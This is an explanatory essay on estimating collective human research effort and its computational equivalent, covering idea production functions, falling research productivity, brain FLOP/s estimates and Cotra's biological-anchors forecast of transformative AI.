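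An experiment in which people had to infer a hidden rule fits the middle row. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four found the correct rule about as often as the second-best of four individuals, but matched the best individual at rejecting wrong rules. It is hard to prove a rule correct from limited evidence, but one counterexample is enough to reject it. In a second experiment, with more time and evidence, groups matched the best individual at both finding the correct rule and rejecting wrong ones.

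The gain also depends on whether people can split the task. Five people searching an archive can each take a fifth of the boxes and finish in about a fifth of the time, but they save no person-hours. Splitting a task saves person-hours only when people are good at different things, or when each gets faster by repeating one part.

Communication reduces the gain, especially if everyone has to talk to everyone else. Five people form ten pairs and ten people form 45, so doubling the group more than quadruples the number of possible conversations. The navigation team avoids much of this loss by passing short messages in a fixed form.

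The table below gives rough values for a group of five, using the same assumed success rates as before.

| Kind of task | Example | What five people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| One step, with an answer that is easy to recognise | Finding the trick in a puzzle | Up to 5 individuals |
| Two or three steps that need different skills, each easy to check | Designing and debugging a device | Up to 18 or 71 individuals |
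| An answer that is hard to recognise | Choosing between two theories on thin evidence | About 1 individual, or fewer if most people are wrong |
| Separate parts that need little discussion | Searching an archive | Up to 5 times the speed, with no saving in person-hours |
| Linked parts with a tight deadline | Navigating near land | No finite figure if solo workers always run out of time |

The values of 18 and 71 are calculated, and no experiment described here has measured a gain that large. Each of Shaw's groups of four was worth roughly five or six people working alone, with wide margins of error. For a small group working for an hour or so on a problem with a checkable answer, a forecaster could reasonably put the group's worth at between half and twice its headcount. That range covers only the gain from collaboration, since the people working alone had inherited knowledge too.

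## How research effort turns into new knowledge across a society

Groups in the laboratory work on one problem for an hour or so. A society's researchers work for decades on many problems, most of them never meet, and each generation starts from what earlier ones found out. Economists describe this process with an idea production function, a formula for how much new knowledge a society produces in a year. Charles Jones, an economist, proposed a widely used version in 1995:

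new knowledge per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is research labour, A is the stock of knowledge, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much a society gains from extra researchers, and φ (phi) determines how much it gains from what it already knows.

### The penalty for working in parallel

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles how much they find in a year. If λ is 0.75, they find only 1.68 times as much, and if it is 0.5, only 1.41 times. λ could be below 1 because some researchers duplicate one another's work, as Newton and Leibniz did, and because a growing profession may have to recruit less able people. It could also be above 1 if researchers help one another enough to outweigh the duplication.

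The value of λ affects how long one researcher would need to replace upstream work. Suppose a million people do research for a year. The table shows how long one researcher with the same starting knowledge would need to discover as much, ignoring the effect of each discovery on the next.

| λ | Years one researcher would need |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | about 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 |

No single researcher could live long enough to do all this work or learn every field, and nobody has tested the formula on a society with one researcher. But if λ is 0.5, a forecaster who treats all of a society's research hours as necessary could overstate the effort needed to replace that research by a factor of a thousand.

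### Help and hindrance from existing knowledge

φ is above zero if existing knowledge makes research more productive, as calculus did for physics. It is below zero if earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries and left the hard ones. Both effects can operate at once, and φ is the net result. If the stock of knowledge doubles while the number of researchers stays the same, annual discoveries rise by 41 percent with φ = 0.5 and fall by half with φ = −1.

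The formula also gives a long-run growth rate for knowledge:

1. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, g = δ × L^λ / A^(1 − φ).
2. For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of that fraction must grow at the same rate.
3. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1 − φ)g. Setting these equal gives g = λn / (1 − φ).

With λ = 0.75, φ = 0.5 and 2 percent more researchers each year, knowledge grows by 3 percent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, new discoveries continue but the growth rate falls towards zero. These results require φ to be below 1. If φ is exactly 1, as the economist Paul Romer assumed in an influential 1990 model, a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing at a steady rate forever.

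The share of people who do research can't rise forever, so in the long run n can be no higher than population growth. But Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, attributes only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950 to population growth, and most of the rest to more schooling, better use of talent and resources, and a rising share of people in research.

### Falling research productivity

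*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested Romer's assumption by comparing research effort with its results. The paper defined research productivity as the growth rate of a measure of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. It calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so a less able and worse paid researcher counts for less.

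Computer chips are their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of 35 percent a year. Over that period the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each one contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. It is debatable which companies' research counts as chip research, but under alternative industry-wide measures, each researcher's contribution still fell between 8-fold and 26-fold.

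For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by a little less than half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

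The table gives some results from the 2017 draft. The last column is the φ that each result implies if λ is 1.

| Case | Change in research productivity per year | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | −2.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.8 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | −3.5 to −6.2 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −1.5 to 1.9 |

Chips have the highest φ of these, except for cotton on one measure of research, even though research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole. It fell because companies hired so many more chip researchers, while demand for better chips made even expensive improvements worthwhile.

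Bloom and colleagues chose λ = 1 partly because their wage adjustment already allows for less able recruits. If λ were 0.5, the 23-fold rise in effort would count as only a 4.8-fold rise, and economy-wide research productivity would have fallen by a factor of eight to nine instead of 41. Much of the apparent decline could therefore come from researchers getting in one another's way rather than from ideas getting harder to find.

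### Whether growth is a good measure of ideas

All of these calculations measure new ideas by percentage improvement. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the research, questions why proportional improvement should be the benchmark. By that measure, doubling the transistors on a chip was the same advance in 2014 as in 1971, although the later doubling added far more transistors. Doubling every two years for 43 years is roughly a three-million-fold increase. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so the number of transistors each one added per year still rose by a factor of about 165,000. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The choice of benchmark matters less for the economy as a whole, because a φ below zero means that equal absolute improvements have become harder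 too.

The choice of unit also changes φ. If we measured chips by transistors along one edge instead of transistors per unit of area, the growth rate would halve and φ would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, even though the same researchers would be making the same chips. So a φ estimated for one technology doesn't carry over to another.

A more serious objection is that growth depends on things other than ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of seed companies that develop better seeds that farmers don't buy. Yields would stagnate, and Bloom's method would show a fall in research productivity.

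Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents instead, using records of all US private firms with employees. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research and development (R&D) rose between 1977 and 2017. So did breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. A 1 percent increase in a firm's research spending went with a 0.26 percent increase in its patents at the start of the period and a 0.48 percent increase at the end. These figures play the role of λ inside a firm. At those rates, doubling research spending went with about 1.2 times as many patents at the start and 1.4 times as many at the end.

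Patents are an imperfect measure of new ideas because they cover only some of them, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and changes in the law can alter what a patent represents. If firms had simply begun to patent more trivial things, the link between a firm's patents and its growth should have weakened, and it did not. This is good evidence that patent quality did not collapse, but a firm can grow by taking customers from its rivals, which adds little to the whole economy. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) found that returns to research in US manufacturing rose sharply from 1976 to 2018 while innovations became obsolete faster, so firms may be finding as many ideas as ever but losing the benefit sooner.

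Two other explanations concern the researchers and their equipment:

- Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because far more people went to college. They infer ability from earnings, including what people earned when they moved into or out of research. This decline should stop once the share of people in research stops rising, and allowing for it makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high.
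- Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) find that researchers and research equipment are complements, so adding people without instruments yields little. With patents as the output, they find that researchers' productivity rose by about 1 percent a year, and they blame scarce equipment for the apparent shortage of ideas.

Bloom and colleagues have good evidence that steady growth in technology now takes far more research than it used to, but weaker evidence that a typical discovery takes more thought. A forecaster estimating cognitive work needs to know how much more thought a typical discovery takes, so the 41-fold fall in research productivity is better treated as an upper estimate than as a typical value.

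### The burden of knowledge

Discoveries may take more work partly because people have more to learn before they can make them. Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argues that innovators can respond by studying longer or by specialising more narrowly. Longer study leaves less time for discovery. Specialists know less outside their own field, so they need colleagues.

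His data on individual inventors fit this account. Over time, inventors first patented at older ages, stuck more closely to one field and worked in larger teams. Inventors also specialised more and worked in larger teams in fields with more prior knowledge to master, although age at first invention varied little between fields. He explains this by arguing that people won't accept many extra years of training for the same rewards, so in demanding fields they learn a narrower subject instead.

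Teams could also have grown because travel and communication became cheaper, or because equipment became too expensive for one person. Inventors may get their first patents later because degrees take longer for reasons unrelated to the state of knowledge. These explanations account less well for the differences between fields.

A late start can greatly shorten a researcher's best years. If those years end at 45, starting at 28 instead of 23 cuts them from 22 to 17, or by almost a quarter. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Benjamin Jones found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors had, over time, become less productive when young and did not make up for it after early middle age.

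The burden of knowledge also weakens the case that one researcher could replace a million others. Someone who has time to master only one speciality may be unable to make a discovery that combines three. Specialisation therefore gives large teams an advantage that counteracts the duplication of effort captured by λ, while the extra years of study lower φ.

### Population and technology over a million years

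Records of research spending cover less than a century, but population estimates go back much further. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size. A larger population therefore produces more inventions, which everyone can use. He also assumed that, for most of history, better technology allowed more people to survive without making them richer for long. Together, these assumptions imply that a larger population should grow faster.

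World population mostly grew faster as it got larger. It grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, by 0.073 percent from then until 1600, and by about 2 percent in the 1960s. Growth then slowed, which Kremer attributes to rising incomes and falling fertility. The oldest figures are weak evidence, because scholars estimated many of them by multiplying the area people inhabited by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. Some of the early growth in those figures may reflect migration to new continents rather than better technology.

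If ideas were also getting harder to find in this period, the number of people looking for them must have grown fast enough to compensate. *Where I have landed on ideas getting harder to find* similarly argues that growth depends on the balance between harder problems and greater, more efficient effort.

Kremer's other test used regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Regions with more land could support more people, so they should have developed technology faster. The table compares their population densities in about 1500 with the predictions of his simplest model, in which he chose one constant to match the Old World.

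| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Kremer's ranking of the regions by technology matches their ranking by land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, and then Tasmania, whose history is disputed. The chance of four regions falling in this order at random is 1 in 24. If we add Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania whose population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off, the chance is 1 in 120.

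Those odds make luck an unlikely explanation for the ranking, but other causes are harder to rule out. A larger landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate as well as more inventors, and five regions are too few to separate the two effects. The model also predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density. Still, the ranking is hard to explain if the pace of technological progress doesn't depend on population size.

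### Simultaneous discovery and star scientists

Kremer's model includes no particular geniuses. Supporters of the collective brain idea think this is roughly right, because different people often make the same discovery independently. Muthukrishna (2026), in *The ‘lone genius’ myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business*, notes that Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at the theory of natural selection in 1858, the year before Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and argues that without Darwin we would have had the theory from Wallace.

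That is probably true of the theory itself, but less clear for the mass of evidence Darwin had collected over two decades, which helped persuade other biologists. Darwin and Wallace were also both experienced naturalists who had read Thomas Malthus on population, and their case shows how much a discovery can depend on knowledge the discoverers share.

Famous pairs of independent discoverers are a biased sample, because nobody notices when a discovery had only one discoverer. Suppose that each possible discovery has an average of one successful discoverer per generation, and chance determines the actual number. Then 37 percent of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37 percent have one and 26 percent have two or more. Multiple discoverers are therefore common, but most of the discoveries that are made still depend on one person, whose absence would delay them by about a generation. With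 an average of three discoverers, 80 percent of possible discoveries would have at least two. Historians can't easily work out the average by counting multiple discoveries, because rivals usually stop working on a problem once someone publishes a solution.

Scientists' early deaths give more direct evidence. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent scientists who died unexpectedly. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) looked at whole fields in the life sciences. After an eminent scientist died, collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published markedly more, drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers.

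Losing a star scientist changes a field, though not always for the worse. But these scientists had already made the discoveries that made them famous, so we can't infer from their deaths what would have happened if they had never lived.

Exceptional ability and population size can both help explain how many discoveries a society makes. If only one person in a million can make a certain kind of discovery, a country of 100 million has about 100 such people and a country of 10 million has about 10. The number of discoveries would then rise in proportion to population, even though every discovery came from a genius. Data on population and technology therefore can't settle the dispute between Pinker's side and Henrich's.

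### Why λ and φ are hard to separate

Long-run growth depends on λ / (1 − φ), and many pairs of exponents give the same ratio. Charles Jones's rounded figures for the US economy, λ = 1 and φ = −2, give a ratio of about one third. Every row in the table below has that ratio and so fits the same steady growth. The last two columns show what would happen if the number of researchers suddenly rose tenfold and then grew as before.

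| λ | φ | New knowledge in the first year | Eventual stock of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.75 | −1.25 | 5.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |

Each figure is relative to what would have happened without the extra researchers. The rows agree on the distant future but differ by more than a factor of five on the first year. They also differ on whether existing knowledge helps or hinders research.

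Kremer had the same problem. Under his assumptions, the history of population determines only one combination of the exponents, λ − (1 − φ)/3, which must equal about 1. Both λ = 1 with φ = 1 and λ = 2 with φ = −2 would fit. To choose between such pairs, he assumed that modern technology grows by 2 percent a year and population by 1 percent, and that today's economy follows the long-run formula. Those assumptions make λ equal to 2(1 − φ), and solving the two equations gives λ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5. With λ = 6/5, twice as many people would invent 2.3 times as much. But L in this calculation is the whole population, so the result isn't directly comparable with estimates for professional researchers.

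Separating the exponents requires accurate records of research effort and the stock of knowledge, and the two have to change independently. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain that effort is hard to measure because it is often unclear whose work to count. For a chess program, L could be the few people who write the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. When the developers of the chess program Stockfish adopted neural networks in 2020, its efficiency jumped, although much of the research behind neural networks had nothing to do with chess. Erdil and colleagues report that they often can't even reject λ = 0, which would mean that extra researchers make no difference. This reflects poor measurement more than it suggests that λ is really 0.

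Published estimates vary accordingly. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier studies whose exponents run from 0.10 to 0.85 for research effort and from 0.02 to 1.44 for the stock of knowledge (φ). Many of these studies counted patents, which partly explains why their values of φ are much higher than the −2 estimated from economy-wide productivity. Two reviews cited by Erdil and colleagues found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra effort and weak ones to a larger stock of knowledge.

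For a sudden change in the number of researchers, a forecaster could reasonably try values of λ from about 0.25 to 1, choosing φ each time so that the pair still fits the historical growth rate. Varying the two exponents independently would include pairs that don't fit that rate. For a gradual change over many decades, the forecaster needs only the ratio, not the individual exponents.

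## Converting human cognitive work into computation

To compare person-years of research with AI training runs, a forecaster has to convert the person-years into FLOP by multiplying the time people spent thinking by the rate at which a brain computes. The rate is harder to find. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists published estimates that range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s.

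### How much computing a brain does

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can perform, which is different from asking how many FLOP/s a brain contains. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer could work out how many bricks would be enough to do the same job, but a better design might need fewer, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "is". To estimate the FLOP/s needed, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

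Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts signals between brain cells:

1. A brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which one neuron signals to another.
2. Each synapse receives a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second.
3. The simplest model needs one FLOP per signal, to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Allowing up to 100 FLOP covers learning and other complications.

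The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Calculating when each of the brain's 10^11 neurons fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, depending on the model, or 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for all the neurons.

Many earlier estimates assumed 10 or even 100 signals a second at each synapse. Carlsmith prefers a lower rate because signals use energy. By one calculation, an average of only 1.8 signals a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Counting only the moments when a signal arrives is a bigger worry, because a simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

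The other three methods serve mainly as checks. One takes a job that computers can already do, such as recognising images, and scales up from the part of the brain that does it to the whole brain. This gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith had to guess how much of the visual system the job occupies. Another method compares how fast brains and supercomputers move information, and gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The last uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. A brain running on 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so this suggests a ceiling on the brain's computation. The ceiling isn't strict, because a brain might compute in ways that erase very few bits.

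Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a human brain, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10^21. Both judgements are based on thin evidence. Biologists had mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. The totals below use 10^15 FLOP/s, and each could easily be a hundred times too high or too low.

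### From one lifetime to everyone who ever lived

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used this rate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to forecast when companies could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumes that a person reaches peak productivity about a billion seconds, or 32 years, after birth. Multiplying this time by 10^15 FLOP per second gives the lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP.

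The same multiplication works for larger groups. Only the first total in the table is Cotra's. The rest are simple products, not published estimates.

| Whose thinking | Multiplication | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One person to age 32 | 10^9 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 |
| The world's researchers, one working year | 10^7 people × 7.2 × 10^6 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s | 7 × 10^28 |
| Everyone alive, one year | 8.3 × 10^9 people × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.6 × 10^32 |
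| Everyone who ever lived, from births | 1.17 × 10^11 births × 25 years × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s | 9 × 10^34 |
| Everyone who ever lived, from population | 2 × 10^12 person-years × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^34 |

The second row assumes 10 million full-time researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million in 2018, and the number has been rising.

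The last two rows differ because the usual figure for births doesn't fit an average life of 25 years. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* arrives at 117 billion births by assuming that life expectancy was only about 10 years for most of history. At that rate, people could have kept their numbers up only by having about 80 babies a year for every 1,000 people. *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) objects that no documented population has had such short lives over a long period. It assumes a life expectancy of about 24 years for farming societies and arrives at 66 billion births. (The bureau's table also appears to contain a mistake in the other direction. At its own birth rate, a population of at least 2 million would have had at least 6.7 billion babies between 50,000 and 8000 BC, but the table shows 1.1 billion.)

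This dispute hardly affects the estimate of total computation, which depends on how many people were alive in each year. If lives were shorter, there must have been more births to produce the same population, and the two effects cancel. The population figures in both sources add up to roughly 2 trillion person-years. That makes 6 × 10^34 FLOP the better total, although 10^35 is close enough for most purposes. Today's population would perform 6 × 10^34 FLOP in about 240 years.

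### Human history beside evolution

Cotra's evolution anchor covers all animals with neurons, and Cotra derives it in three steps:

1. Nervous systems appeared somewhere between 600 million and a billion years ago, or about 10^16 seconds.
2. For most of that time, the typical animal was probably tiny. Cotra uses nematodes, a group of small worms, as a stand-in and assumes that 10^21 were alive at any moment.
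3. A nematode such as *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so Cotra allows each worm 10^4 FLOP/s.

The product is 10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP, or about 1.6 million times the total for everyone who ever lived. Humans are a small part of the total because there have been so few of them for so little time. The 7 billion people in Cotra's calculation perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP each second, not far below the worms' 10^25.

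Cotra spent less time on this anchor than on any other, and the 1.6-million-fold gap is uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, started instead from the energy that Earth receives from the Sun. They assumed that nature as a whole turns energy into computation no more efficiently than a human body does. This gave them an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure. Their best guess by the same method was 1.8 × 10^37 FLOP, about 300 times the human total, and their lower bound was 1.8 × 10^35 FLOP, three times the human total.

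### Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before announcing a proof in 1993, then repaired a gap in it with a former student, Richard Taylor. Seven working years of 2,000 hours come to about 5 × 10^7 seconds, or 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about a twentieth of the lifetime anchor.

Wiles built on the work of other mathematicians, who had shown in the 1980s that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a kind of equation that people had studied for generations. He proved enough of that conjecture to settle the theorem. Suppose all the mathematics behind the proof took 100,000 person-years, the equivalent of 1,000 mathematicians working for a century. That is about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 14,000 times what Wiles did.

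The 100,000 is an assumption, and everything depends on it.

| Assumed upstream work | For example | FLOP | Multiple of Wiles's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 person-years | 50 mathematicians for 20 years | 7 × 10^24 | 140 |
| 10,000 person-years | 200 mathematicians for 50 years | 7 × 10^25 | 1,400 |
| 100,000 person-years | 1,000 mathematicians for a century | 7 × 10^26 | 14,000 |
| 1,000,000 person-years | 10,000 mathematicians for a century | 7 × 10^27 | 140,000 |

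A reader might choose the first row to count only the specialists whose results Wiles used directly, or the last row to count most of modern mathematics, on the grounds that nobody could have known in advance which parts would be useful. Both choices are defensible, and the two rows differ by a factor of a thousand.

The multiples don't depend on the brain estimate. If a brain does 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, Wiles's total and the upstream total both rise a hundredfold, so the ratio between them stays the same. A forecaster can compare one person's contribution with society's using only person-years, but needs an estimate of brain FLOP/s to compare either with a machine.

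### How much of the total is useful work

Whatever computation rate is assumed for one brain, the population totals are upper bounds on useful thinking, and probably very loose ones, because brains also compute while people sleep, walk or worry about money. A full-time researcher works for less than a quarter of the hours in a year. During working hours, the brains of all the world's researchers do about 0.03 percent of the computation that human brains do annually. Farmers, mechanics and parents also produce plenty of useful knowledge, so the true share of useful thinking must be higher, but nobody has measured it.

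Even concentrated thought uses only part of a brain. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) notes that fairly small AI models can already recognise handwritten digits or choose a competent move in the board game Go, and infers that most tasks need a small fraction of the brain's computation. A mathematician's brain also controls posture and processes vision, and the 5 × 10^22 FLOP for Wiles includes that computation.

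A great deal of human thought goes into learning what other people already know. If a billion people each spend 200 hours learning algebra, their brains perform about 7 × 10^29 FLOP, ten times the annual total for the world's researchers, without adding anything to algebra. This learning is useful because people can't use algebra until they learn it, but an estimate of the computation needed to create algebra should exclude it. If a machine could copy what it had learned to other machines, they would not need to repeat the learning.

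The total of 6 × 10^34 FLOP also includes work that benefited no later person, because people forgot techniques, lost manuscripts or died before telling anyone what they had found. If a thousandth of all human thought had added to knowledge that survives, the useful total would be 6 × 10^31 FLOP. That fraction is made up, and there is no good way to choose a better one.

### Experiments and the environment

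The totals also leave out much of what produced human knowledge, so they aren't an upper bound on the computation needed to produce it again. For example, a plant breeder who crosses two kinds of corn learns the result by waiting a season to see what grows. A machine without a field would have to simulate the corn, which could take far more computation than the breeder's brain did. Wiles's proof is an unusually favourable case for the method because pure mathematics needs few experiments.

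Estimates of the computation needed to reproduce evolution show how large the omission might be. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate the world those animals lived in. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several estimates of this missing part. Simulating a world as simple as the video game Minecraft for a billion years would add about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a simulation as detailed as a model of Earth's atmosphere would add about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible beside Cotra's estimate. But a blogger who tried to allow for every atom in living things and their surroundings arrived at 10^60.

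The right figure depends on how much detail intelligence needs in order to evolve, and Ahuja and Schmidt found no reliable way to determine this. The same uncertainty affects human knowledge, though probably less. People can do experiments in the real world, and so could a machine with access to a laboratory.

### Does FLOP make sense for social work?

One reason to doubt FLOP as a measure is that it ignores communication. Carlsmith acknowledges that a computer also needs memory and the ability to move information quickly, and that arithmetic is often not what limits its performance. Ignoring communication is a bigger problem for groups. Five people in separate rooms perform as many FLOP as five people who talk to one another, and a team that has trained together performs as many as an equally large team of strangers. Counting FLOP therefore misses the differences that experiments on groups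 detect.

Counting operations also misses what a person gains from culture, because it measures how much thinking people did but not how good their methods were. For example, someone who learns Hindu-Arabic numerals can solve more arithmetic problems with the same number of operations, but their brain's 10^15 FLOP/s stays the same.

Ahuja and Schmidt call the conversion "weird" and repeat a comparison with a Victorian scientist predicting spaceships by extrapolating the size of ocean-going ships. Size is easy to measure, but spaceflight depended on rockets. They also point to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Training it took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much computation as Cotra's ancestral worms performed in two seconds, or as the brains of about 21 people perform by age 32. Neither comparison gives much idea of what GPT-4 can do.

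These objections are good ones if FLOP is supposed to measure knowledge or intelligence. They matter less if it measures only the amount of an input, as hours measure a builder's labor. A client wants to know how many hours a job took, even though an hour of bad bricklaying counts the same as an hour of good work. A figure of 7 × 10^26 FLOP for the mathematics behind Fermat's Last Theorem means that computers matching those mathematicians' brains, each running at 10^15 FLOP/s, would perform that many operations in the same working time. It doesn't mean that a machine would need that many operations, or that performing them would be enough to find the proof.

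It is therefore safest to work in person-hours as far as possible and convert to FLOP only at the end, using the full range of estimates for the brain's FLOP/s. For the mathematics behind Fermat's Last Theorem, 1,000 to 1,000,000 person-years at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s comes to between 7 × 10^22 and 7 × 10^29 FLOP. That range runs from about 1/300 of the compute used to train GPT-4 to about 34,000 times as much.

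## What the estimates change in AI forecasts based on the brain

Cotra's 2020 report is the best-known AI forecast based on the brain. It is now mostly of historical interest, since Cotra had revised her forecast to earlier dates by 2022. But its structure shows where such a forecast would account for the help individuals get from society, and how much difference that would make.

### Six anchors

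Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. The estimates from six anchors spanned 14 orders of magnitude, and Cotra weighted them by plausibility.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
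| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The neural network anchors carry most of the weight. They start with a model that does 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times the rate assumed for a brain, and estimate its training with a multiplication:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

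The number of training examples a model needs grows with its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Cotra works through a small case, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. It would be between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per second of experience. It would need about 6.5 × 10^10 examples, each lasting an hour because it takes roughly that long to see whether someone is learning the game. Training would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, close to what OpenAI later used to train GPT-4.

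Cotra calls the length of an example the effective horizon. A trainer knows at once whether a model predicted the next word correctly, but may have to wait years to see the results of a model running a company. The short-horizon anchor covers examples of up to 17 minutes, the medium one up to about a week and a half, and the long one up to 32 years. Cotra named the horizon as the biggest source of uncertainty in these anchors.

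The genome anchor also assumes examples that last for years, but it cuts the number of parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. Cotra doubted that anyone could quickly design a model that compact.

The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that one brain performs by age 32, but its median is a thousand times higher. Cotra gives four reasons for the increase:

- AI models need much more data than people do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play.
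- If a model has to be larger than a brain, the cost rises twice, because a larger model does more arithmetic per second of experience and also needs more experience.
- Things that engineers build tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts.
- Evolution may have given babies a head start with faces, solid objects and the structure of language, which a machine might have to learn.

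Cotra called the choice of a thousand somewhat arbitrary and then raised the median again, to 10^28. If a training run only slightly bigger than those of 2019 were enough, some company would probably have done one already.

None of the four reasons concerns teaching or inherited knowledge, though every adult brain behind the anchor has had both. Cotra comes closest to the subject when discussing horizons. Small children work for adults' immediate approval, but adults can approve of homework, which benefits the children years later. Similarly, human feedback and demonstrations might let an AI learn far-sighted behaviour from short examples. That would lower the requirement in the neural network anchors but would not change the lifetime anchor.

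### From computation to dates

To get a date, Cotra had to estimate when a company could afford the computation. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of the draft report, lists her assumptions. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the richest country.

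These assumptions gave transformative AI an 8 percent chance of arriving before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra also published a conservative and an aggressive version. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as 2 percent in the conservative version, 18 percent in the best guess and 45 percent in the aggressive version.
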